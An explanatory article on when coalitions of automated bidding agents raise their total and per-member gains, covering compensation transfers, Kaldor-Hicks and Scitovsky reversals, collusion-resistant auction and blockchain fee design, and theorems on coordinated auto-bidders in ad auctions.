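# Total and per-member gains when automated agents form a coalition and share the surplus

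## What it means for a coalition of agents to gain

A coalition of automated agents is a group of programs that act in the same market and choose their actions jointly, usually because one company runs them all. Such a group can often earn more than its members would earn separately, chiefly because they stop driving up prices against one another. Even when the total rises, one member may earn less than it would have alone, while another gains more than the whole increase. Whether the group can correct this depends on whether its members can pay one another and how they agree to split the proceeds. Much of the recent research concerns online advertising, where most advertisers leave the bidding to software and a single agency often bids for several competing firms.

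### Auto-bidders and the companies behind them

An auto-bidder is a program that bids in repeated auctions to meet an advertiser's goal within a budget or a return target. Advertisers used to submit a separate bid for each collection of keywords. Under the newer system, they state a goal and a few limits, and the program turns these into a bid each time an ad space comes up for sale, using predictions of how well the ad will do there (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes one such program with the example of an online shoe store that wants $5 of sales for each $1 it spends on ads. The store sets a target of 500%, and the software tries to maximize sales value while keeping the average return at that level. By spring 2021, more than 80% of Google's advertisers used some form of automated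 bidding, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

Similar programs operate in other markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists Tesla's Autobidder, which bids in the electricity market for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, and pricing software from vendors such as Revionics, which changes retailers' prices many times a day in response to competitors. A specialized program such as an auto-bidder has an explicit objective, although it can meet that objective while the business using it does badly. More general agents take a broad instruction and make their own plans. Developers specify these agents' goals imperfectly, so, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents*, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing."

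Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, distinguish two kinds of coalition in ad auctions. In one, several advertisers have their auto-bidders coordinate, perhaps through a shared agency. In the other, one advertiser with several ads or campaigns has its auto-bidders coordinate rather than bid separately.

Agency coalitions arose as more advertisers handed their campaigns to specialist agencies, a trend that Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, report has been under way since at least 2011. Many of these agencies belong to a few networks, seven in the United States, that do all their bidding through central trading desks. The same desk therefore often bids for several advertisers in one auction, and it can lower what they pay even if no client asked it to.

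Google applies a version of the one-owner arrangement. When several campaigns in an account could fill the same ad space, Google generally puts forward only the one with the highest Ad Rank, a score that reflects the bid and the ad's quality and context. According to Google's *How Performance Max interacts with other campaigns in your account*, the purpose is to keep campaigns in one account from driving up each other's bids.

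For a firm that owns every campaign, the total gain is nearly all that matters, since one campaign's loss and another's gain end up in the same accounts. An agency's clients are separate businesses, so a client whose results get worse has little reason to care that the others did well.

### How a second-price auction rewards coordination

A bidder's utility from an auction is the value of what it wins minus what it pays, so a bidder that wins nothing and pays nothing has a utility of zero.

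In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 8. Any bid above 8 wins the item for 8 and yields a utility of 2, while any bid below 8 loses and yields 0. If the rival had bid 12, the bidder could have won only by paying 12, at a loss of 2. A bidder who cares only about utility and has no budget limit therefore does best to bid what the item is worth to them.

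Google's search auction resembles this textbook rule. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* explains that the winner of a position pays only what it takes to beat the competitor immediately below, or the reserve price (the seller's minimum) if there is no such competitor. But Google also weighs the quality of the ad, so a lower bid can win a better position. Some ad markets have dropped the second-price rule. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google's ad exchange moved in 2019 to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid.

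Suppose two members of a coalition value an item at 10 and 8, and the outside bid is 5. The outside bid is the highest bid from anyone not in the coalition, and Guan and colleagues let it include the seller's reserve price. If both members bid their values, the first wins, pays 8 and earns 2. If the second stays out, the first still wins but pays 5 and earns 5. The second earns nothing in either case, so the coalition's total rises from 2 to 5. The extra 3 comes from the seller, whose revenue falls from 8 to 5.

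The saving is the gap between the second member's value and the outside bid, so it shrinks as the outside bid rises. With an outside bid of 7, the saving is 1. With an outside bid of 9, the first member pays 9 whatever the second member does, so coordination saves nothing. The gain also depends on which member stands aside. If the first member had stayed out instead, the second would have won at 5 and earned 3, which is 2 less than the coalition earns when the second stays out.

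The idea of sending a single representative to bid for a coalition is older than bidding software. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, credit it to work by Daniel Graham and Robert Marshall in 1987. Coalitions coordinate differently under other auction rules. In a first-price auction, keeping the second member out saves money only if the first also lowers its bid. When one auction sells several ad positions, the coalition may not need to keep anyone out. Decarolis and colleagues describe an agency that controls the two highest bidders and lowers the second one's bid, which can reduce the first one's price while the second keeps its position.

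### How a member can lose

In the single auction above, coordination hurts neither member. Repetition and budgets can change that.

Suppose the same auction runs twice, with the same values and the same outside bid, and the first member has a budget of 12 for both rounds. If the members bid independently, the first faces a price of 8 each time and can afford only one item, on which it earns 2. The second member wins the other item at the outside bid of 5 and earns 3. If they instead coordinate so that only the member with the higher value bids, the first member faces a price of 5 each time, spends 10, wins both items and earns 10. The total doubles from 5 to 10, but the second member wins nothing and is worse off by 3.

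Chen and colleagues warn of the same pattern in a more elaborate model, where a simple way of picking the representative can make strong bidders stronger and weak ones weaker. They require a good coordination rule to leave every client at least as well off as at the baseline, where all members act independently. In their baseline, every member runs the best available individual bidding program, which makes the test fairly demanding.

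A member thinking of quitting compares staying with its outside option, which is what it would get by leaving, given what the remaining members then do. In a coalition of two, the outside option is the baseline, because one member's departure leaves nobody to coordinate with. In a larger coalition, the others may carry on without the leaver, who could then do better or worse than at the baseline. Decarolis and colleagues assume in their model that a client who considers leaving anticipates how both the outsiders and the remaining clients will respond.

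### Total and per-member guarantees

Researchers who study coordination offer two kinds of guarantee. A total guarantee is a proof or finding that the sum of the members' utilities does not fall when they coordinate. A per-member guarantee is a proof or finding that no member's utility falls. A per-member guarantee implies a total guarantee, because a sum cannot fall if none of its parts does, but the reverse does not hold.

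Suppose two agents, A and B, earn 4 each when they act alone, but A earns 9 and B earns 1 when they coordinate. The total rises from 8 to 10, so a total guarantee holds, but a per-member guarantee fails because B loses 3. A gains 5, so it can compensate B for the full loss and still come out ahead.

| | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Together, no payment | 9 | 1 | 10 |
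| Together, A pays B 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Together, A pays B 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Together, A pays B 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Any payment from A to B between 3 and 5 leaves neither agent worse off than it was alone. B would be worse off if it received less than 3, and A would be worse off if it paid more than 5. Payments within that range divide a surplus of 2, but the total doesn't determine how much of it each agent should get.

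Such a payment, called a transfer, can go directly from one member to another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way. In advertising, the money would more likely pass through the agency. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) models an agency that pays the auction on its clients' behalf and then settles with each client separately. In the example with values of 10 and 8, such an agency could pay the auction 5, charge the first client 7 and give the second client 2. The first would then earn 3 instead of 2, the second would earn 2 instead of nothing, and the agency would break even. The agency could also charge the first client 8, give the second nothing and keep the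 remaining 3, which would leave both clients exactly as well off as at the baseline. Romano and colleagues include the agency's earnings in the total they maximize, so a high total in their model need not mean that clients do well.

They also consider a stricter setting in which the agency may charge clients but never pay them. They think this is more realistic, since an agency might lose customers if some paid and others received money for taking part in the same auction. Under that restriction, the agency could not send cash to the second member in the two-round example, and would have to make up the loss by letting that member bid and win more often.

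A deeper problem with payments is that the members may not be pursuing money. The arithmetic in the table assumes transferable utility, meaning that a payment takes exactly as much utility from one member as it gives another. But many auto-bidders maximize the value of what they win rather than utility. They do so under a return-on-spend constraint, which requires the value won to be at least a set multiple of what the program pays. Suppose that multiple is one, and a program can buy one ad worth 10 for a price of 4 and another worth 6 for a price of 12. Buying both brings in a value of 16 for a spend of 16, which just satisfies the constraint. A utility-maximizing bidder would buy only the first ad, for a utility of 6. The value-maximizing program buys both, which raises its value from 10 to 16 but lowers its utility from 6 to zero.

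Researchers disagree about how much a higher total is worth to a coalition. When members' values differ, Guan and colleagues prove only that the total improves, and they defend this result by arguing that members "may redistribute the extra utility among themselves." Chen and colleagues call monetary transfers unrealistic in ad auctions, because advertisers enter them mainly to win exposure for their products, and design rules meant to benefit every client without such transfers. Their objection carries some weight for a firm that wants its brand in front of buyers this month, but less for one that would happily take the cash and advertise elsewhere.

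*Multi-Agent Receding Horizon Games Framework for Autonomous Market Participation* (2026) simulates a week of electricity trading and compares a group of energy assets that trade individually with the same group acting as a coalition. Total profit rises from $2,900 to $3,970 in the coalition, largely because assets with their own renewable supply use that power instead of buying from the grid when prices are high. Every asset also earns more than it did alone, without side payments, so each has a reason to join. The rise in total profit alone would not have shown whether each member gained.

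Most cases are less convenient and raise two questions. The first is when a higher total is enough, which depends on whether the winners can compensate the losers and whether they will. The second is how dividing the proceeds affects the coalition. If A offers B only 3, B gains nothing by joining and will leave for a slightly better offer. With more than two members, subgroups can also compare what they receive with what they could get elsewhere. Cooperative game theory offers several rules for dividing a total, including the core and the Shapley value, and the choice between them affects who joins, who leaves and what members are willing to reveal about their values.

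## When a higher total can leave every member better off

If the members of a coalition can pay one another freely, they can turn any rise in their total into a gain for each member. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions about the payments.

### The compensation argument

Let gᵢ be member i's utility in the coalition minus its utility at the baseline. Some gᵢ may be negative. Let G be the sum of gᵢ over all n members, and suppose that G is at least zero. Each member then receives a transfer of G/n − gᵢ, and a member whose transfer is negative pays that amount.

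The transfers sum to zero because the n shares of G/n add up to G, and so do the gᵢ that the rule subtracts. The coalition therefore needs no outside money and has none left over. Each member ends up with its own change, gᵢ, plus its transfer, G/n − gᵢ, which comes to G/n. Every member is better off than at the baseline by this same amount if G is positive, and neither better nor worse off if G is zero.

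In the earlier example, A gains 5 and B loses 3, so G is 2 and A pays B 4. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) gives an example with four bidders, in which one loses 10 by changing its bid and the other three gain 4 each. The total again rises by 2, so each bidder's share is 0.5. The three bidders that gained pay 3.5 each, and the one that lost receives 10.5. All three have to contribute, because any two have gained only 8, which does not cover the loss of 10.

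Any split of G into nonnegative shares, equal or not, leaves every member at least level with the baseline. If G is negative, no balanced set of transfers can do this, because the members' final changes must still add up to G. A coalition with perfect transfers can therefore avoid making any member worse off exactly when its total does not fall.

### What the argument assumes

A higher total can leave every member better off only if the members can pay one another, and researchers disagree about whether advertisers can do so. Compensating a losing member by letting it win more often may reduce the total.

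Taxes and transaction fees can also prevent full compensation by taking a cut of what A sends to B. If they take 20%, A must pay 3.75 for B to receive the 3 it needs, which leaves A 1.25 ahead. If they take 40%, A must pay its whole gain of 5, and neither comes out ahead. Above 40%, B would need more than A has gained. In general, if the winners gain a total of W and the losers lose a total of L, the winners can fully compensate the losers as long as the share lost is no more than (W − L)/W. In Gafni's example, W is 12 and L is 10, so the limit is about 17%, although the total rises by 2 in both cases.

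For a higher total to guarantee that payments can leave every member better off, a unit of money must be worth the same to everyone. Suppose A gains 5 units of utility and B loses 3, but a dollar is worth one unit to A and only half a unit to B. A can pay at most $5 without ending up worse off, which gives B 2.5 units and still leaves B with a loss of 0.5, even though the total has risen. Payments can also make up for B's loss when the total falls. If A gains 3 and B loses 4, the total falls by 1, but if a dollar is worth one unit to A and two to B, A can pay $2, which fully compensates B and leaves A with a gain of 1.

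Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Any sum of their readings depends on the weight given to each, and equal weights are just one choice. A coalition can avoid some of this trouble by measuring gains as the money each winner would pay for the joint plan and losses as the money each loser would need to accept it. In the deal that failed, A would pay up to $5 but B would need $6, so the total was −$1. In the deal that worked, A would pay up to $3 and B would need only $2, so the total was +$1. The sign of the dollar total was therefore correct for both deals.

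Someone must also be able to verify the baseline. A member's gain depends on what it would have earned alone, which nobody can observe while the coalition is running. Under the equal split, a member that understates its gain by d receives an extra d × (n − 1)/n. If B claims a loss of 5 instead of 3, the apparent surplus drops from 2 to 0 and A's payment rises from 4 to 5. If A also understates its gain by 2, the reported gains total −2, and the two may abandon a plan that would have earned them 2. An agency with records from before the coalition formed can estimate the baseline, but the estimate becomes less reliable as prices and competitors change.

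*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that suggests this problem is hard to remove. When a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, no trading rule can at once give both a reason to report honestly, complete every worthwhile trade, balance the payments and leave neither side worse off for taking part. A compensation deal is similar because B is in effect selling A the right to coordinate and only B knows what that costs it.

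Finally, A's promise to pay B must be binding. A usually collects its gain first, and after that, paying B only costs it money. An agency that handles both clients' money can make the transfer itself. On a blockchain, members can use a smart contract, a program that makes a payment automatically once certain conditions hold. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, see the ease of making such deals as a key difference between blockchain auctions and traditional ones. Without either arrangement, A may still pay if it expects to need B's cooperation again.

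### When agents value the same payment differently

Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis (2026), in *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents*, prove a version of the compensation result in which money need not be worth the same to everyone. Their agents are investors who each have their own market to trade in and can also agree on exchanges with one another. These exchanges are typically payments that depend on how events turn out and always add up to zero. They call an exchange beneficial if it lowers no agent's best achievable expected utility and raises at least one agent's, and strictly beneficial if it raises every agent's.

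Each agent's preferences and trading opportunities imply a price that it would put on a small payment in any given event. The main theorem is that every agent can gain if and only if some available exchange has a total value above zero when each agent values its own part at its own prices. The theorem also shows that if some exchange benefits at least one agent and harms none, another exchange benefits every agent, provided the agents can make fixed cash payments to one another. An agent that gains can then pass a little of its gain to all the others.

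In one of their examples, two agents both give an event a 25% chance but can invest in different stocks. As a result, a promise to pay 1 if the event happens is worth 0.5 to the first agent and costs the second only 0.352 to make. If the second agent makes this promise for free, the first gains 0.5, the second loses 0.352, and the total gain is 0.148. To split that gain equally, at 0.074 each, the first agent pays the second 0.426 for the promise. This is the same G/n − gᵢ transfer as before.

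The proof then scales down the whole deal until it is too small for the agents' dislike of risk to cancel the gain. At that size, each agent's utility rises roughly in proportion to 0.074 times the value it places on a little extra money. That value must be positive but can differ between agents.

The theorem also rules out gains in some cases. If the agents can exchange only fixed amounts of cash, any payment that helps one agent hurts another. No beneficial exchange exists either if each agent can already trade every risk in its own market and the group has no riskless profit to collect. In the simplest case, where the agents have no markets and start with certain wealth, whether a beneficial exchange exists depends only on whether their beliefs about probabilities differ enough, given the exchanges they can make. Their attitudes to risk affect how large the exchange should be, but not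 whether a beneficial one exists.

When agents agree too strongly about which products are best, no assignment of products can beat a random draw for all of them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses a matching mechanism that has a guarantee about total utility but none for individual agents. In a worked example with three agents, every possible assignment leaves at least one of them worse off than its baseline.

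Doldi and colleagues assume smooth utility functions, so their theorem does not directly cover an auto-bidder that maximizes value under a strict return-on-spend constraint. The theorem also shows only that a good exchange exists, so the agents still have to find it, agree on a price and keep their promises.

### Who receives compensation

A company that owns every agent in a coalition can ignore most of these conditions, but it needs to measure all its campaigns in the same units. A total that adds clicks from one campaign to sales from another would be of very little use.

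When the agents have different owners, the coalition can compensate members while it operates. *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents* (Fele, Debada and colleagues, 2021) builds such compensation into software that controls parts of a larger system, such as regions of a power grid. Each controller tries to keep its own costs low, but its actions disturb its neighbors. Controllers that share information and plan together can lower their combined cost, although one of them may have to accept a higher cost. Pairs of groups therefore bargain over whether to merge and how to redistribute the benefit, so that the others compensate any member whose cost rises.

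Coordination uses communication and computing power. Fele and colleagues include this in the coalition's cost and assume that it grows with the number of members, so the coalition of all controllers is not always the most efficient. In the compensation argument, G should likewise be the total gain after subtracting the cost of running the coalition.

In many other cases, the winners could compensate the losers but do not, and economists have argued for decades about whether the higher total still counts as an improvement.

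### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that the gains were large enough to cover the losses, and that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question. Hicks wanted reformers to be more explicit about what form compensation might take.

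A total guarantee in a coalition without payments is much the same test on a smaller scale.

Interfluidity's *Welfare economics*, an essay on an economics blog, describes one defense of the test, which is that economists could measure whether a change increases output and leave politicians to decide who gets it. Friedman's *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* describes an older defense, from Alfred Marshall. The same sum of money may matter more to one person than to another, but Marshall expected these differences to usually average out when a change affects many people.

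A coalition that bids in many auctions can use a similar defense. Suppose that in each auction one of two members, chosen at random with equal odds each time, ends up 5 ahead of its baseline and the other ends up 3 behind. Each member gains 1 per auction on average. After 100 auctions, each member's expected gain is 100, and the probability that a given member is behind is about 0.6%.

But this works only if the members take turns. A member must be on the winning side in at least three auctions out of eight to break even. If it wins only a quarter of the time, it loses 1 per auction on average. Chen and colleagues warn that a simple coordination rule might keep favoring the strongest bidder. Weaker members would then be in this position.

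The most obvious objection is that unpaid compensation does nothing for the people who lose. As Interfluidity puts it, "Nobody harmed by a change can eat a 'potential' Pareto improvement." (A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and hurts no one.) Friedman adds that the test was meant to avoid comparing people's utilities but doesn't, because anyone who approves a change without compensation has to judge that the winners' gains matter more than the losers' losses. Friedman thinks economists should make that comparison openly.

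A government can impose a change on people who lose from it, but a client who loses from joining an agency's coalition can take its business elsewhere.

### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change can pass the test, and once the change has happened, undoing it can pass too.

Interfluidity illustrates the problem with a winemaker and a distiller who each prefer the other's drink. Suppose the winemaker values a bottle of bourbon as much as two bottles of wine, and the distiller values a bottle of wine as much as two of bourbon. Their land yields 10 bottles of bourbon and 5 of wine. Rezoning some cornfields as vineyards would change this to 5 of bourbon and 10 of wine, making the winemaker richer and the distiller poorer. In the table, each person's favorite drink scores 2 points a bottle and the other drink scores 1. The points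 show only which outcome each person prefers, so they don't need to be added across the two people.

| | Winemaker has | Distiller has | Winemaker's points | Distiller's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rezoning | 4 bourbon | 6 bourbon, 5 wine | 8 | 16 |
| After rezoning | 5 bourbon, 6 wine | 4 wine | 16 | 8 |
| After rezoning, with compensation | 5 bourbon | 10 wine | 10 | 20 |
| Rezoning undone, with compensation | 10 bourbon | 5 wine | 20 | 10 |

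Rezoning helps the winemaker and hurts the distiller. But the winemaker could give the distiller 6 bottles of wine, which would leave them with 10 and 20 points, up from 8 and 16 before the rezoning. Both would be better off, so the change passes the test.

Now suppose the rezoning goes ahead, the winemaker pays nothing, and someone proposes to undo it. Undoing it would help the distiller and hurt the winemaker. But the distiller could give the winemaker 6 bottles of bourbon, which would leave the winemaker with 20 points and the distiller with 10. Both would have more than the 16 and 8 they had under the rezoning, so undoing the rezoning passes the test.

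The contradiction arises because the mix of drinks changes along with who is rich. Extra wine is especially useful when the distiller, who loves wine, can afford most of it, and extra bourbon is especially useful when the winemaker can afford most of that. Neither output is larger under every way of sharing it.

Scitovsky proposed to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This prevents two states from each being judged better than the other, but it can still rank several states inconsistently. *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive* gives an example with four states, in which B improves on A, C on B and D on C, but D does not improve on A. Paul Samuelson proposed a much stricter standard in 1950, under which a change is an improvement only if, for every way of sharing the old output, some way of sharing the new output is better for everyone.

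Economists disagree about how often reversals occur in practice. *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis* argues that they are not a serious objection to ordinary cost-benefit studies, and cites work that found them unlikely in most applications. The exact conditions for a reversal have been hard to establish. In *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe published an erratum to their earlier claim that, with fixed production possibilities, a reversal requires a good that people buy less of as they get richer.

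The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists some simple cases in which adding up gains is safe, including when there is only one good and when relative prices stay the same. A coalition whose members all care about profit in dollars fits the one-good case. A reversal becomes possible if members want different things, such as video ads for one and search ads for another, coordination changes the mix of ads they win, and they have no cash to compensate each other.

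### Why auction designers also use the total

Auction designers study coalitions from the seller's side. They want rules that leave bidders no reason to collude, and they often judge a coalition by its joint utility, the sum of its members' utilities. Assuming that the winners will pay the losers is optimistic for a bidder deciding whether to join, but cautious for a designer trying to prevent collusion, because some of those deals might really happen.

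Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, compare two standards for auctions. An auction is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport its members' values in a way that helps one member and hurts none. The stricter standard requires that no coalition up to a given size can raise its members' total utility by misreporting. A misreport that helps one member and hurts none raises that total, so an auction that meets the stricter standard also rules out such misreports by coalitions up to that size. An auction can be group strategyproof and still fail the stricter standard, because a misreport can raise the total by helping one member more than it hurts another.

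Their example is a rule for sharing a fixed cost of $100 among buyers of a digital good. The rule finds the largest group whose members each bid at least an equal share of the cost, and charges each of them that share. Suppose there are 100 buyers. One values the good at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. If everyone bids honestly, the full group fails because one bid is a cent short of $1. Members of any smaller group would each have to pay more than $1, so only the last buyer qualifies, and that buyer pays the full $100 and gains nothing.

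If the buyer with the lowest value bids $1 instead, all 100 get the good for $1. That buyer loses 1 cent, the last buyer gains $99, and the rest break even. The rule still counts as group strategyproof because someone loses. However, a 2-cent payment from the last buyer to the one who lost would leave both better off, and the joint-utility standard counts this as a violation.

Very few auctions meet the stricter standard. Goldberg and Hartline prove that if an auction rules out joint gains even for pairs, it must offer each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's bid. Suppose one bidder's bid affects how well another does. A large change in that bid can be divided into many small steps, each a small misreport by a bidder whose true value lies where the step begins. The partner's total gain stays the same however many steps there are, while the bidder's total loss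 keeps shrinking as the steps get smaller. With enough steps, at least one must give the partner more than the bidder loses, so the pair can profit from it.

Fixed prices can reduce the seller's profit because the seller has to choose them without learning anything from the bids. If bidders' values can lie anywhere between $1 and $100, Goldberg and Hartline's bound implies that no such auction can guarantee more than about 22% of the profit from the best single price. They therefore also design randomized auctions that prevent joint gains with high probability rather than always. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* similarly finds that when a buyer purchases many identical units from several suppliers, only a fixed price per unit prevents collusion if the suppliers can exchange money and units among themselves, but more complex rules also work if they cannot.

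Research on blockchain fees uses the joint-utility standard in a setting where private payments are easy. A blockchain is a shared ledger that grows one block of transactions at a time. Users offer fees to get their transactions into the next block, and the miner who assembles the block chooses which to include. Some fee rules also "burn" part of each payment, destroying the money instead of giving it to the miner.

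*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Tim Roughgarden, 2020) explains why the total is the right measure for deals between a miner and users. Payments from users to the miner stay within the group and cancel out of the total, while burned fees reduce it. Since the members can divide their joint utility however they like through private payments, they can turn a higher total into a gain for each of them. The analysis therefore does not need to predict how they will divide it.

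*Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) distinguishes two main standards based on joint utility. A fee rule is side-contract-proof if no coalition of the miner and some users can raise its joint utility by departing from the rule, given the other users' bids. This protects both the other users and the blockchain. A fee rule is proof against off-chain agreements if the miner and all the users get their highest joint utility when the miner follows the rule and each user follows some fixed, sensible way of bidding. That group includes every user, so this standard only stops it from taking money from the blockchain, for instance by avoiding fees that the rule would burn. Gafni and Yaish prove that side-contract-proofness is the stricter standard.

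Chung and colleagues show that when block space is limited, no fee rule under which users are meant to bid their true values can meet even the weaker standard while also giving each user and the miner, acting alone, a reason to follow the rule. Gafni and Yaish find that the only rule without randomness that satisfies all these requirements is one that never accepts a transaction.

Gafni later showed that, under a mild condition on how the rule breaks ties, if a miner and a large group of users can exploit a fee rule, so can a miner and at most two users. In the example where one bidder loses 10 and three others gain 4 each, no single winner could cover the loss. But if the bidder changes its bid in small steps, in at least one step it loses less than one of the winners gains, and those two can make a deal with the miner. The result matters because Ethereum, the blockchain in Roughgarden's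 study, adds a new block about every 12 seconds, which leaves little time for a large group to agree.

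## What has been proved about coordinated auto-bidders

A coalition can compensate members who lose only if coordination raises its total gain. Guan and colleagues prove that coordination raises the total for auto-bidders that maximize value under a return-on-spend constraint. If the members are alike, each of them gains, but if they differ, the proof covers only the total. Chen and colleagues study bidders that maximize utility within a budget. They look for a rule that leaves no member worse off, even when members differ and cannot pay one another.

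In both papers, only one member at a time bids for the coalition. The papers differ on how to choose that member and on whether money can make up for lost ads.

### Coordination among similar members

In Guan and colleagues' model, N members bid in a long series of single-item second-price auctions. Each member's value for each item is a random draw from the same distribution, and the outside bid comes from a separate, fixed distribution. The assumption that members are alike has some basis, because ad platforms usually select similar advertisers to compete for the same space.

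Each member's program maximizes the total value it wins while keeping its total utility at or above zero. This rule covers any return target, because a program that must win $5 of value for every $1 it spends behaves like one that must win only $1, once it divides all its values by 5.

The theorems concern programs that overbid, meaning they bid at least an item's value. A program that never bids above an item's value always satisfies its constraint, but it may miss items it could have afforded.

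Under the coordination rule, the member with the highest value in each auction bids whatever its program recommends, and all the others bid zero. This saves money whenever the second-highest value in the coalition is above the outside bid. It can also lead to losses, because a program that bids aggressively may win items for more than they are worth.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest values in the coalition, and let d be the outside bid. Guan and colleagues define

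Δ = E[(v₂ − d)⁺ − (d − v₁)⁺],

where E stands for the average over all possible values and outside bids, and the ⁺ turns any negative number into zero. The first term is the average saving from keeping the second member out. The second is the average loss on overpriced items if the coalition wins every auction, whatever the price. If Δ is at least zero, every member's expected utility rises by at least Δ/N per auction, for any program that overbids.

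One of their examples has four members, with values and outside bids all uniform between 0 and 1. For a given v₂, the outside bid is lower with probability v₂, and the gap then averages v₂/2, so the average saving is v₂²/2. With four members, v₂² averages 2/5, so the overall average saving is 1/5. By the same reasoning, the average loss for a given v₁ is (1 − v₁)²/2. Since (1 − v₁)² averages 1/15, the overall average loss is 1/30. Δ is therefore 1/5 − 1/30 = 1/6, and each member gains at least 1/24 per auction.

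The same calculation for other coalition sizes gives Δ = (N − 2)/(2(N + 2)).

| Members | Average saving | Average loss | Δ | Guaranteed gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.024 | 0.214 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.341 | 0.008 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

With two members, the saving and the loss cancel out, so the theorem guarantees only that neither member is worse off. Guan and colleagues prove that Δ is at least zero for any large enough coalition if values and outside bids can fall anywhere in the same range. As the coalition grows, its two highest values both approach the top of the range, where outside bids rarely exceed them. But in the uniform case, the guaranteed gain per member peaks at five members, because the saving then grows too slowly to offset the larger number of members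 sharing it.

### Why every member gains

The proof also considers a third case, in which all members bid exactly what each item is worth to them. Members that overbid independently can't earn more utility than they would in this case, because a member's own overbidding only adds items that it wins at a loss, and overbidding by the others only raises the prices it pays.

It remains to compare coordination with this truthful case. A member that doesn't have the highest value wins nothing either way. For the member that does, the result depends on the outside bid:

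- If the outside bid is below the member's value, it wins in both cases. Under coordination it saves v₂ − d if v₂ is higher than d, and nothing otherwise.
- If the outside bid is between the member's value and its bid, it wins only under coordination and loses d − v₁.
- If the outside bid is above the member's bid, it wins in neither case.

The average change is at least Δ for any bid, and exactly Δ when the bid is so high that it always wins. Each of the N identical members has the highest value in 1/N of the auctions, so each gains at least Δ/N on average.

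The uniform example confirms this. If all four members bid their values, each would earn 1/30 per auction. If they coordinated and always outbid the outsiders, the coalition would win items worth 4/5 on average and pay 1/2 on average. Each member's share of the difference would be 3/40, which is 1/24 more than if they all bid their values.

This is an average, so an unlucky member could still end up behind. Guan and colleagues show that the chance of this becomes very small over many auctions. After 100,000 auctions in the uniform example, a given member has a more than 99.5% chance of being ahead by at least 2,083.

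### What happens when the condition fails

Suppose two members face two outsiders who bid their values, and all four draw their values uniformly between 0 and 1. The outside bid is now the higher of two random values, so the coalition is less competitive. The average saving is 1/30 and the average loss is 2/15, so Δ is −1/10.

Guan and colleagues construct a program that does badly whenever Δ is negative. It bids an item's value until the first time it has to bid zero, and then makes the highest possible bid whenever it represents the coalition. Members that bid independently never bid zero, so they keep bidding their values. Under coordination, each member soon has to bid zero, and after that it wins every auction in which it represents the coalition, whatever the price. In the example with two outsiders, each member is worse off in expectation than under independent bidding from the third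 auction on, and its expected loss after 100 auctions is about 4.9.

No sensible advertiser would use this program, but it shows that a guarantee covering every overbidding program requires the condition on Δ. Many individual programs would do better. For example, a program that always bids an item's value never loses from coordination, whatever Δ is. A larger coalition can also restore the guarantee. Against the same two outsiders, Δ is still slightly negative with three members but positive with four.

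### Does the coalition win more value?

These programs don't maximize utility, so a gain in utility helps them mainly by leaving more room under the constraint. To show that members also win more value, Guan and colleagues study a family of learning programs called mirror-descent algorithms. Such a program bids 1 + 1/λ times an item's value and starts with λ = 1, so its first bids are twice what the items are worth. A profitable win lowers λ, which raises later bids, while a loss raises λ, which lowers them.

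For these programs, coordination never reduces the coalition's average total value in the long run. This holds whether Δ is positive or negative.

The proof replaces the coalition with a single imaginary bidder, which values each item at the highest value any member places on it and competes only against the outside bid. When members bid independently, a winning member never values the item more than the imaginary bidder does and never pays less than the outside bid. The imaginary bidder could therefore win the same items with at least as much value and utility. Since the members' programs come close to satisfying their constraints over many auctions, the imaginary bidder would too.

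Independent members therefore can't win more in total than the imaginary bidder's maximum. Coordinated members reach that maximum, and their programs all settle at the same λ, where the member with the highest value bids as aggressively as the constraint allows.

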